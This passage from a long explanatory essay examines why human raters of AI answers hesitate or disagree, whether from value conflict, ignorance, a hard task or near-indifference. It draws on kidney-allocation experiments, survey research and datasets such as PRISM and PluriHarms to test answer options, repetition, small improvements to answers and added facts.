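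The model also can't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. The researchers used the third type to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test set of real requests, by how much the answers were likely to divide raters. When they read the 50 most divisive examples, 21 involved one answer that complied and another that refused, and 8 involved a vague prompt. Disagreement over refusals is mostly about values, while a vague prompt calls for a clearer question, but the researchers had to read the examples to tell these cases apart.

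### Votes and times together

Decision times might provide information that the votes leave out. The following table shows imagined results from ten raters judging pairs of answers to the patient who wants to stop taking his drug.

| What is going on | Vote | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Five are sure candour matters more, five are sure kindness does | 5–5 | 20 seconds |
| All ten feel torn between candour and kindness | 5–5 | 60 seconds |
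| None knows the drug, and all guess | 5–5 | 20 seconds |
| The answers are nearly identical, and all look for a difference | 5–5 | 60 seconds |
| All know that stopping suddenly is dangerous | 10–0 | 20 seconds |
| All wrongly believe that stopping suddenly is harmless | 10–0 | 20 seconds |
| All feel torn but lean slightly towards candour | 10–0 | 60 seconds |

The times separate the confident opponents from the uniformly torn raters, which the votes alone cannot do. But they don't separate the confident opponents from the guessers, or the torn raters from the nearly indifferent ones. The confidence ratings collected by Riedler and colleagues showed that confident opponents are a realistic possibility.

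Raters who share a false belief are the hardest to detect, because they answer quickly, agree with one another and may be very sure. *Subjective Logic Encodings* treats confidence, reliability and disagreement as three separate indicators partly for this reason. An earlier study, *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019), suggests that agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. Crowd workers marked passages in medical texts, and the researchers scored the difficulty of each sentence by how well the workers' marks matched a reference. The correlation between this score and agreement among the workers was only 0.30 to 0.34. The reference for that comparison came from a predictive model standing in for experts, so the model's mistakes may have weakened the correlation.

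Small panels add another problem because their votes vary by chance. If 80 percent of all possible raters prefer one answer, a panel of three will still split 48 percent of the time. If all possible raters are evenly divided, a panel of three will be unanimous 25 percent of the time. A single split among three raters is therefore weak evidence that opinion is divided, and even weaker evidence of the reason for the division.

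Missing labels can look like disagreement between raters. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) analyses emotion labels from three assistants on 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two assistants had labelled 1,593 and 1,369 passages, but the third had labelled only 184. Treating the blanks as "no emotion" would have made this unfinished work look like a great deal of disagreement. Öhman and colleagues also found that assistants differed in which emotions they were willing to assign together. They call these patterns signatures rather than causes, because their data cannot establish why any particular disagreement occurred.

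If the same people rate many items, their other choices can help explain a disagreement. A rater who always prefers the kinder answer probably chose it on the disputed item without much struggle. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for safety ratings in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They used 350 conversations between users and AI systems, which 123 people had each rated as safe or unsafe. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules to predict which conversations that person would call unsafe, then compared those rules with ones fitted to experts' ratings.

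Some raters marked conversations as unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, although the instructions asked only about the AI system's reply. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the task, which calls for better training of raters. Other raters objected when the system changed the subject instead of refusing. The safety policy didn't clearly cover this case, so the remedy is a clearer policy. Demographic groups also differed, for example on whether it was acceptable to steer a believer in a flat Earth gently towards another topic. The researchers see these as differences in values, which call for deliberation about whose views should count. They admit that an unclear policy is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

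The rules describe what a rater responds to, but not why. Someone who takes the user's behaviour into account may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and thought them wrong. The method also doesn't account for hesitation. It assumes that each rater applies a fixed policy, so a rater who is torn and rates similar conversations differently would just be harder to predict. Asking raters directly might settle such cases, but Oesterling and colleagues chose not to rely on explanations, which are costly to collect and which people may make up after the fact.

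## Can raters say why they hesitated?

Raters can report hesitation only if the rating form has a place for it. If the form has only two buttons, the torn pharmacist and the rater who has never heard of the drug must each press one, and both picks enter the data as ordinary preferences. Developers can add options, such as a tie or a request for a written reason, but each records something different.

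### What each answer option records

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, already gave people two extra options. They showed pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers turned each usable answer into two weights, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and trained the reward model to minimise

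$$-\mu_A \log \sigma(d) - \mu_B \log \sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is A's lead over B in the model's scores. A preference for A sets the weights to 1 and 0, and "equal" sets both to one half. The researchers left incomparable pairs out of the training data.

Suppose the reward model puts answer A ahead by 2 points. If the pharmacist presses "equal", her rating adds 1.13 to the loss, and training pulls the two scores together, treating the two answers to the patient as equally good. If she presses "cannot compare", her rating adds nothing to the loss and doesn't change the gap. Neither button records that she thought a lot was at stake.

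Later collections of ratings for AI answers use other scales, but none has an option for value conflict. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues had raters pick an answer and then grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The last grade combines near-indifference with ignorance. On *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a website where visitors compare anonymous AI models, people can also choose a tie or say that both answers are bad. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked for a graded preference and a written justification.

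A graded scale measures only the net preference. The earlier conflicted rater (pulls of +0.8 and −0.6) and the nearly indifferent one (+0.2 and 0) both favour A by 0.10, so both should tick "slightly better". A form could distinguish them by asking separately how strong the reasons are for A and for B. The first rater would report 0.40 and 0.30, and the second 0.10 and 0. Stated strength may still be useful for training, but it doesn't show why a preference is weak.

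| Option | What it records | Who might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | direction | everyone |
| "Equal" | no net preference | nearly indifferent, torn or guessing raters |
| "Cannot compare" | no verdict | torn, uninformed or overloaded raters |
| "Not enough knowledge" | admitted ignorance | uninformed raters who know it, and some who want to save effort |
| Graded strength | size of the net lead | torn and nearly indifferent raters both choose "slightly" |
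| Written reason | whatever the rater can put into words | any rater, though the reason may be invented |

### Raters who may not skip

Some projects let raters skip items they don't understand. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had withdrawn this option from some Gemini raters who worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Raters had previously been instructed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new guidelines barred them from skipping prompts that "require specialized domain knowledge". Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they had no knowledge of the area. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

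One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better qualified. GlobalLogic's "super raters" did include small groups with highly specialised knowledge, and some raters had doctorates in physics, according to a 2025 Guardian report reposted on casilli.fr as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It added that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. So the episode is not evidence that uninformed ratings trained Gemini, but it shows two ways to handle a rater's ignorance.

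The new rule could produce better data in one respect, because a rating with a note records a judgment as well as an admission of ignorance, and a skipped item records no judgment. A developer could use what the rater thought of the layout and ask a specialist about the facts. This works only if the note stays attached to the rating. Suppose a rater who has never heard of the drug compares advice to reduce the dose over six weeks with advice to stop tomorrow, and prefers the second answer because it is tidier. Without the note, the rating looks like a preference for stopping tomorrow. Writing notes also takes time, and *AI Has a Secret* (2025), a blog post on later reporting about these raters, relays workers' accounts that managers again told them to put speed before accuracy.

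### What a coin flip can mean

In the first kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, people flipped a coin 30 percent of the time on average, but the number who did so ranged from 7 to 35 of the 62 people, depending on the question. (The published table gives 2 for one question, but the totals add up only if that number is 26.) Across the 15 questions, the correlation between the number of coin flips and the size of the forced group's majority is almost exactly zero, so people did not tend to flip more often on the questions that divided the forced group more evenly.

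On one question, the forced group voted 54 to 6 for the same patient, yet 35 people in the group that could flip a coin did so. McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that may explain such results. When two patients differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin preferred to do that. The forced vote produced a large majority from a weak preference that most people shared. A Bradley–Terry model would convert a 90 percent majority into a score lead of 2.2, whether the preferences behind it were weak or strong.

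The researchers suggest that some people flipped a coin because they thought it unfair to choose between the two patients based on so little information. That is a considered judgment about fairness, and more information or time might not change it.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited larger groups and gave each person 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated features. After they excluded people who had offered a kidney to a patient described as already dead, 132 remained in each group. In the group with the coin, 26 people never used it. For each of the other 106, they fitted several models to half of the answers and tested them on the other half. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the typical probability that each model assigned to a person's actual answer in the test half. Guessing among the three options would give 33 percent.

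| The person is undecided when | Best fit for | Probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| the patients differ little in value | 29 people | 43% |
| both patients are attractive | 22 | 44% |
| the patients differ greatly in value | 11 | 41% |
| both patients are unattractive | 8 | 41% |
| neither patient is better on every feature (conflict) | 0 | 39% |
| *Standard choice model* | 5 | 41% |
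| *Random choice* | 1 | 33% |
| *Neural network* | 30 | 32% |

The neural network fitted the first half of the answers almost perfectly but did slightly worse than guessing on the second half, so it had mostly memorised the first. Among the other models, no single account of indecision suited everyone. Even the odd idea that people are undecided when one patient is much better than the other was the best fit for 11 people. But the differences between these models are small, and 20 answers are few for choosing between them.

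The conflict model fitted nobody best, but this is weak evidence about value conflict in general because the model defines it so strictly. It scores each patient only by the feature on which that patient compares worst. In the patient example, if candour favours A by 0.8 and kindness favours B by 0.05, the model with a threshold of zero predicts indecision, even though A's advantage is much larger. If people favour patients who are younger, drink less and have more dependents, about 59 percent of the random pairs of patients would involve conflict by this standard.

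Flanigan and Si describe their own notion of conflict as a hybrid of two other models in the table, one in which both options are attractive and one in which they differ little in value. Those two models fitted 51 of the 106 people best. But a person who flips a coin because the patients differ little may be nearly indifferent rather than conflicted. The choices and coin flips therefore don't establish why a person hesitated, even after careful modelling.

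It is also hard to predict when a person will flip a coin. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 30 answers from each person in the second experiment and tested them on the remaining 10. The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the person's own flips.

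### Hesitation in people's own words

People can explain themselves more fully in an interview than by pressing a button. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Flanigan and Si later searched these interviews for signs of indecision.

Six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and said that more information about the patients might change their decision. They came close to saying that they hesitated out of ignorance. Participants also ignored some features to simplify the decision, which suggests that part of the difficulty was handling so much information. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, so they were still working out what they thought while they explained it.

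Besides the hedging, self-correction and statements of difficulty mentioned earlier, Flanigan and Si looked for going back and forth between the patients and for discomfort with having to choose at all. They coded the transcripts both by hand and with a language model. Of the 20 participants, 18 (90%) showed at least one marker, and 8 showed markers on two or more choices. These counts imply that between 26 and 34 of the 60 choices, or roughly half, had a marker. If each choice had an even chance of producing one, about 17 or 18 participants would show at least one, which is close to the 18 observed.

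The markers don't identify conflict by themselves. The code for explicit difficulty includes three phrases that most naturally suggest different things: value conflict ("I'm torn"), ignorance ("I'm not sure") and near-indifference ("it's close"). Separate codes for these phrases would have been more informative. Hedges such as "I guess" may just be a habit of speech, and people who think aloud for an interviewer probably correct themselves more than people who press a button.

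Even the participant who expected to sleep badly after choosing may have hesitated for more than one reason. The choice was between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant wondered whether the dependent was a child, since 10 years could then make the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult". This person seems to have felt a conflict, but also lacked a fact that might have affected the choice.

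*The Italian epistemic marker mi sa* suggests that readers would struggle to sort such phrases reliably. Participants in this language study were asked what a speaker conveys with the Italian for "I do not know whether". About 48 percent chose that the speaker is uncertain, and 51 percent chose that the speaker doesn't know. The researchers suspect that the second option was hard to understand as worded, which may have affected the split. A developer who sorted raters' comments by wording would face similar problems.

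### What people mean by "neither"

Survey researchers have faced this problem for longer. Many surveys ask people to agree or disagree with a statement and offer "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. People may choose that answer because they are indifferent, because they are torn, or because they have never thought about the matter. *I have to pick a percentage now* (Kowalski and Perrin, 2024) uses 20 interviews to examine the different things people mean by such answers.

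Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, tested the matter more directly by asking people what they had meant. In 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 people across Britain and asked each person one question, about either their satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology for Britain, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. The answer card didn't list "don't know", but interviewers recorded it when people said it.

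Anyone who gave the middle answer got a follow-up question. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion, that their opinion was "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. People in the last group then explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations where they could.

| Topic | No opinion | Neutral opinion | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
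| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Most of the middle answers were therefore what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people with no settled opinion. When asked about the European Commission, 30 percent of people had first seemed neutral and 29 percent had said they didn't know. After the follow-up, only about 5 percent were neutral and 52 percent had no opinion. Before this correction, men were significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women. Afterward the difference was no longer significant, partly because the researchers had fewer usable answers left.

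The study is good evidence that a middle answer can hide ignorance, but it can't show how often such an answer hides conflict. The follow-up had no option for people who felt torn. Someone with strong views on both sides of the argument about modified food might have chosen "right in the middle" or said they didn't really have an opinion. The coders counted as neutral three people who explained their answer on the Commission by saying it was a balance of good and bad, or that it depended on the issue, although a torn person could well say the same. They also counted as neutral three people who said the Commission did not have Britain's interests at heart, which sounds more like a complaint.

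Sturgis and colleagues deliberately picked topics that few people had thought about, so the share of hidden ignorance is probably near the top of the range. Raters of AI answers sometimes face equally unfamiliar topics, particularly if they aren't allowed to skip any. But raters comparing two answers to a question about party games would presumably declare far fewer ties out of ignorance.

### Why people misreport their reasons

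People may choose the middle answer because they are embarrassed to admit that they don't know. Sturgis and colleagues tested this idea indirectly. When asked about the European Commission, 46 percent of those who chose the middle answer despite having no opinion were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of those who said "don't know". People who follow politics presumably feel that they ought to have a view. The other two topics showed a similar pattern with interest in science, though the difference for nanotechnology narrowly missed statistical significance.

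Raters who work alone at a screen may worry about their pay or losing access to future tasks, even though they have no interviewer to impress. Admitting ignorance is riskier for a pharmacist hired for her knowledge of drugs than for a student who rates jokes. The raters whose admissions of ignorance would be most informative may therefore be the least willing to make them.

Adding a "don't know" button doesn't necessarily help. Later in 2008, Sturgis and colleagues asked a fresh sample about the Commission and modified food, and listed "don't know" on the card for a random half. On the Commission, this raised the share of "don't know" answers from 24 to 31 percent, but the extra answers came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The share of middle answers hardly changed (25 and 24 percent), and most of them still came from people who had no opinion.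 On modified food, listing the option made almost no difference to the share of "don't know" or middle answers.

A "don't know" button attracts people who want to finish quickly. The designers of a Spanish panel survey, described in *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis*, left it out partly for this reason. They let respondents skip questions instead, because forcing an answer would frustrate respondents and raise ethical concerns. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, found that studies disagree about whether an explicit "don't know" option affects data quality.

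An honest "don't know" can discard information too. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a study of tests of knowledge about autism, explains that people may know enough to rule out some answers but not enough to choose between the rest. In the patient example, a rater might know that stopping suddenly is dangerous but not how slowly to reduce the dose. That is enough to reject an answer that recommends stopping tomorrow. If the rater pressed "not enough knowledge" out of modesty, the developer would lose a sound judgment.

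Researchers can also misread an honest answer. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) used restaurant reviews that people had labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise. About 52 percent of the labels were "unknown", and the researchers took these as a measure of ambiguity in the text. But a rater might label noise "unknown" because the review never mentions it, or because the review calls the room "lively", which could be praise or a complaint. Only the second review is ambiguous in the ordinary sense.

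Written reasons avoid some of these problems because raters don't have to fit their thoughts into someone else's categories. But people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some of their reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had. A rater who picked an answer on a whim may likewise write that it was more accurate, especially if the guidelines stress accuracy.

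Some self-reports are still useful. A rater who writes "I don't know whether this drug causes withdrawal" has identified a missing fact that a developer can supply. A comment like "B was clearer" is less useful because raters could give that reason for almost any choice.

Developers could also list reasons for hesitating among the answer options. Dickerson and colleagues replaced "flip a coin" with four options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither deserves it, they are too similar, or "I need more information". They tested these only on language models, which rarely chose them, so the experiment can't show whether people would use such options accurately. None of the four describes conflict exactly. For AI answers, a better wording might be "each answer is better in a way that matters to me".

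In the British survey, a follow-up question revealed ignorance that the "don't know" button had missed, which suggests asking raters for their reason in a second step. A developer could limit the extra work by asking only after a tie. But raters who are paid by the item would soon notice that a tie leads to another question, and some would start picking a winner to avoid it.

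## Does repeating or changing the question separate the causes?

Even when raters can't explain why they hesitated, their response to a change in the task may reveal the cause. A developer can show the same pair again, improve one answer slightly, supply a missing fact, or let raters who disagree talk to each other. The table gives the most likely result for each cause. If two causes have similar entries in the same row, that test can't separate them.

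| Test | Value conflict | Ignorance | Hard task | Near-indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | may switch | switches if guessing, repeats a false belief | may switch through slips | may switch |
| Improve one answer slightly | still torn | still doesn't know which is better | may miss the improvement | an exact tie breaks, a near-tie may not |
| Add facts | little change | answers become more predictable | more to read, so perhaps worse | little change |
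| Discuss | may stay split | an informed rater can persuade the others | misreadings come to light | somebody gives way |

### Asking the same question again

Some of the researchers behind the kidney interviews also tested repetition on a larger scale. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people in up to five sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, with eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, so most answers come from people who saw each repeated pair at least six times.

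The software changed the order of the facts and swapped left and right at random, so people were less likely to recognise a pair. Without the swapping, somebody who picks the left-hand patient whenever in doubt would look perfectly consistent.

Depending on the pair, 6 to 20 percent of answers on average went against the person's usual choice. Because the "usual" choice is whichever one came up more often, a person who tossed a coin every time would go against it less than half the time, averaging 34 percent over six showings and 38 percent over ten. People's answers to the least stable pair were therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure chance.

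The six pairs differed in how many trade-offs they contained. In one of the two easy pairs, the first patient stood to gain more years of life and the second was better on the other seven features. Two of the harder pairs had two features in favour of each patient and four ties, and the other two had four features in favour of each. People were significantly less consistent on the four harder pairs. Value conflict could explain this, but adding trade-offs can also bring the two patients closer in overall value. The next table shows the problem in Flanigan and Si's terms, with equal weight for all eight features, a pull of 0.4 for each feature that differs, and the earlier thresholds of 0.25.

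| Features for A, for B, tied | Valence | Net direction | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | prefers A |
| 2, 2, 4 | 0.20 | 0 | indifference |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | conflict |

The easy pair in the first row has a clear winner and the other two pairs don't, so people could be less consistent on those two just because the lead is smaller. Comparing the second row with the third would be more informative. Neither pair has a leader, but twice as much is at stake in the third row, so people should waver more there if conflict itself makes them waver. The researchers' overall test shows that the six pairs differ, but it doesn't isolate this comparison. People also don't weigh eight features equally, so a proper version would have to match the pairs on each person's own weights.

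Keswani and colleagues also measured how difficult each pair was for each person. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the person's answers on the pairs that did not repeat, with a weight $\beta_F$ for each feature $F$, and defined

$$\text{difficulty}(A,B) = -\Big|\sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)\Big|$$

Difficulty is 0 when the two patients have equal scores and becomes more negative as the gap grows. Consistency was 4.3 percentage points lower when the two scores were one unit closer. Like any score difference, difficulty cannot distinguish value conflict from near-indifference.

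Slower answers also tended to be less consistent. The researchers scaled each person's response times from 0 (fastest) to 1 (slowest), and consistency was 8 points lower at the slow end than at the fast end. Somebody who relied equally on two features would be about 8 points less consistent than somebody who relied on one.

The researchers take these links as evidence that changed answers are more than random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because random noise around fixed scores would also produce it. In a Bradley–Terry model, a person gives the same answer twice 79 percent of the time when one option scores 2 higher than the other, and 50 percent of the time when the scores are equal. The link with time is more interesting because it holds after allowing for difficulty. People who answered slowly may have been torn, or may have struggled to take in sixteen facts at once.

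To look for different kinds of change, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and checked how well each person's models agreed. They then split people at the median on how consistent their answers were and on how well their models agreed. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. The unstable group kept changing how much importance they gave each feature.

Another 55 people changed their answers often but kept roughly the same weights. They used many features and took longer than the group whose weights changed. A torn person who knows what matters should show this pattern, but so should a nearly indifferent one, since fixed weights can also give one option only a tiny lead over the other.

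People with consistent answers tended to simplify over time, relying increasingly on the feature they cared about most. The researchers point out that either fatigue or a preference taking shape could explain this, and a developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue but keep those that reflect a real preference. They conclude that even several sessions of choices aren't enough to tell why an individual changed. The changes still matter for training, because a Bradley–Terry model trained on a single person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

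### Does a changed answer mean that the rater has no view?

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from changed answers. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that, on many political issues, many people's answers at one time had almost no correlation with their answers at another. Converse inferred that these people had only "non-attitudes", meaning they had no opinion to report.

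Ghafouri and colleagues turn this into a procedure for raters. If a rater scores the same item differently at different times, the developer should label the answer a non-attitude and drop it or give it less weight. If the score changes with the wording of an equivalent item, the rater has constructed a preference on the spot. Illogical scores suggest a faulty measurement, such as a rater who misunderstood the task. The developer treats answers that pass these checks as genuine preferences.

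The researchers tried the scheme on PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI answers from 1 to 100. When the same person had rated answers to two nearly identical prompts, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 percent of cases. In 44 of these cases the prompt, the answer and the AI model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement faults and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

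One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would produce such scores. Another person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers called these scores a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced or evasive.

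But all 44 cases were unstable, so the researchers couldn't have sorted them by instability. Instead, they read the content and judged, among other things, whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes and see this as support for the scheme, but much of that result follows from how they coded the cases. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in behaviour.

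The scheme has no category for value conflict. The reply about West might be an example, if the rater cared about both neutrality and frankness and each came to mind on a different day. A careful reader would keep that rating, but an automatic filter would discard it because it uses only the two scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues measure a rater's consistency over time as the share of repeated items that get the same answer, and they suspect non-attitudes when the share is near 50 percent. Suppose the pharmacist is choosing between two answers, and the weight she gives to candour varies a little around one half from day to day. If the pulls are 0.8 in both directions, she will favour each answer half the time and repeat her answer on 50 percent of such items. The less evenly torn rater from the earlier example (pulls of +0.8 and −0.6), who reverses 24 percent of the time, will repeat her answer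 on 64 percent. A rater who knows nothing about drugs but always picks the longer answer will score 100 percent. If the developer repeats mainly contested items, a consistency filter will therefore remove the pharmacist and keep the rater who chooses by length.

Changing the wording has a similar weakness. In PluriHarms, another dataset the researchers used, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words, but people's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of 281 comparisons. In four other pairs, one request was clearly more harmful, but people scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 8 percent of 392 comparisons.

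In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference that depended on surface wording. But the requests described the same danger in different technical terms, and someone who doesn't know how boron controls a reactor may not have realised they were equivalent. The cause would then be ignorance, and a sentence of explanation might have removed the gap.

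Filtering out inconsistent people can also change the values that the data express. In PluriHarms, people with above-median inconsistency scored requests 13 points less harmful on average than the rest. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, since somebody who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent people made the remaining group stricter and reversed the majority's verdict on 19 percent of the requests. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

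Political psychology offers more direct evidence that people with real convictions can change their answers. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, used a survey in which Florida voters said early in 1999 whether they were pro-choice or pro-life, then answered again that June. Of the 418 people in the comparison, 104 gave a different answer in June, and 41 of those switched from one side to the other.

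People who were more certain of their position changed it less if their feelings were mostly one-sided, but more if their feelings were mixed. The researchers suggest that different considerations come to mind on different occasions, and that a confident person trusts whichever ones are present. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), an experimental paper, supports the general idea that certainty amplifies the qualities an attitude already has instead of always making it firmer.

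A developer might therefore combine repetition with a confidence rating. A rater who switches answers but is sure each time may hold two strong considerations, while one who is unsure each time is more likely to lack knowledge. Nobody seems to have tried this with raters of AI answers, and the evidence is mixed even for voters. Luttrell and colleagues cite several studies that found no link between ambivalence and stability. When they reanalysed two of their own studies of students, they found the pattern among those who reported mixed reactions but not among those who reported feeling conflicted. The developer would probably do better to ask raters whether they see strong points on both sides than whether they feel torn.

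### Improving one answer slightly

Philosophers test whether a hesitant person finds two options equally good by improving one of them. In a well-known example from 1974, Ronald de Sousa describes a married woman who hesitates over an offer of 1,000 dollars to spend a weekend being unfaithful. If the money and her virtue were equal in value to her, an offer of 1,500 dollars should settle the matter, because she prefers 1,500 dollars to 1,000. But she hesitates just as much as before.

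The logic takes one line. Let $A^+$ be a slightly improved version of $A$. If $V$ gives the value of each option, then

$$V(A) = V(B) \ \text{ and } \ V(A^+) > V(A) \ \Rightarrow \ V(A^+) > V(B)$$

So if the person doesn't find $A^+$ better than $B$, then $A$ and $B$ can't have been exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang compares the taste of a cup of coffee with that of a cup of tea. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but perhaps not better than the coffee. Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal, and she calls this fourth relation parity.

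One reply is that the person doesn't know which option is better. If the coffee is slightly better than both teas, all three drinks can be ranked on a single scale, and the person hesitates because they don't know the ranking. Donald Regan defended a view like this in 1997. Chang answers that people have some authority over how drinks taste to them, and it is odd to say that someone who has just drunk a coffee and a tea is missing a fact about which they enjoyed more. Also in 1997, John Broome argued that "better than" may be vague in such cases, much as "bald" is, so there may be no fact for the person to know.

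Chang's answer is more convincing for coffee than for most rating work. A rater who compares advice to reduce a dose over six weeks with advice to stop tomorrow may well be missing a fact. The pharmacist is closer to the coffee drinker, since she has both answers in front of her and knows the drug. Still, she might think she hasn't yet found the right balance between candour and kindness for this patient. If she keeps hesitating after a small improvement, that is compatible with either view.

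A developer could run this test on raters by rewriting one clumsy sentence in the candid answer and checking whether they still hesitate. In Flanigan and Si's model, suppose the edit adds 0.1 to the pull towards that answer. The evenly torn pharmacist then has pulls of +0.9 and −0.8. Her net direction is 0.05, far below the 0.21 she needs for a preference, so she stays in conflict. For the rater comparing near-identical answers, the pulls become +0.15 and −0.05. The valence is only 0.10, so that rater stays indifferent. By contrast, the same edit would break an exact tie between two scores.

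In theory, larger improvements would separate the indifferent rater from the pharmacist. The indifferent rater starts to prefer the improved answer once its pull reaches 0.45. The pharmacist still can't choose when the pull towards candour is at its maximum of 1, as long as kindness pulls the other way at 0.8. She can choose if the candid answer is made kinder, so that the opposing pull falls from 0.8 to 0.48. A developer could therefore prepare a series of versions and record what kind of improvement each rater needs and how large it must be. The exact figures depend on where the thresholds lie.

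Ignorance is harder to separate from conflict this way. Take the rater who thinks stopping the drug at once is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, so A is equally likely to lead or trail by 0.8. After an edit that improves A by 0.1, it leads by 0.9 or trails by 0.7. The chance that A is the better answer is still 50 percent, and the rater will still say he doesn't know which is better. But A's average lead has risen from 0 to 0.1, so a rater who acts on averages should now pick A. His reply depends on whether the developer asks which answer is better or which one he would send to the patient.

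That difference might help tell the two kinds of rater apart. An uninformed rater who follows the averages would be swayed by the edit on the second question but not the first, while a torn rater might resist it on both. However, a torn rater who has to choose may also pick the tidier sentence, just to have a reason.

The test also needs reported judgments, because forced choices would show very little. In a Bradley–Terry model, an increase of 0.1 in A's lead moves an even split to 52.5 percent for A. A developer would need about 6,300 ratings of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting such a shift. If the answers run to two thousand words, raters may not notice the new sentence. The developer should first check that raters prefer the edited version to the original when they see the two side by side. If they don't, they didn't see the edit as an improvement, and their hesitation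 between the edited version and the other answer doesn't show whether the original two were equal.

### Adding facts

To test for ignorance, a developer can supply a missing fact and see how the rater responds. The political scientists Michael Alvarez and John Brehm built a research programme on this idea. They distinguish ambivalence, which comes from values that a person can't trade off, from uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information. Information should make an uncertain person's answers more predictable, but *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1997) argues that it can't remove ambivalence.

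Their first study, from 1995, used seven survey questions about whether abortion should be legal in various circumstances. The usual statistical model for yes-or-no answers assumes that everybody's answers are equally noisy. Alvarez and Brehm let the noise differ from person to person:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\left(\frac{x\beta}{\exp(z\gamma)}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. The top of the fraction is the person's lean, which depends on characteristics $x$. The bottom is the spread of the noise, which depends on characteristics $z$, such as how much the person knows and how firm their opinion is. If the lean towards yes is 1, the person says yes 84 percent of the time when the spread is 1, but only 69 percent of the time when the spread is 2.

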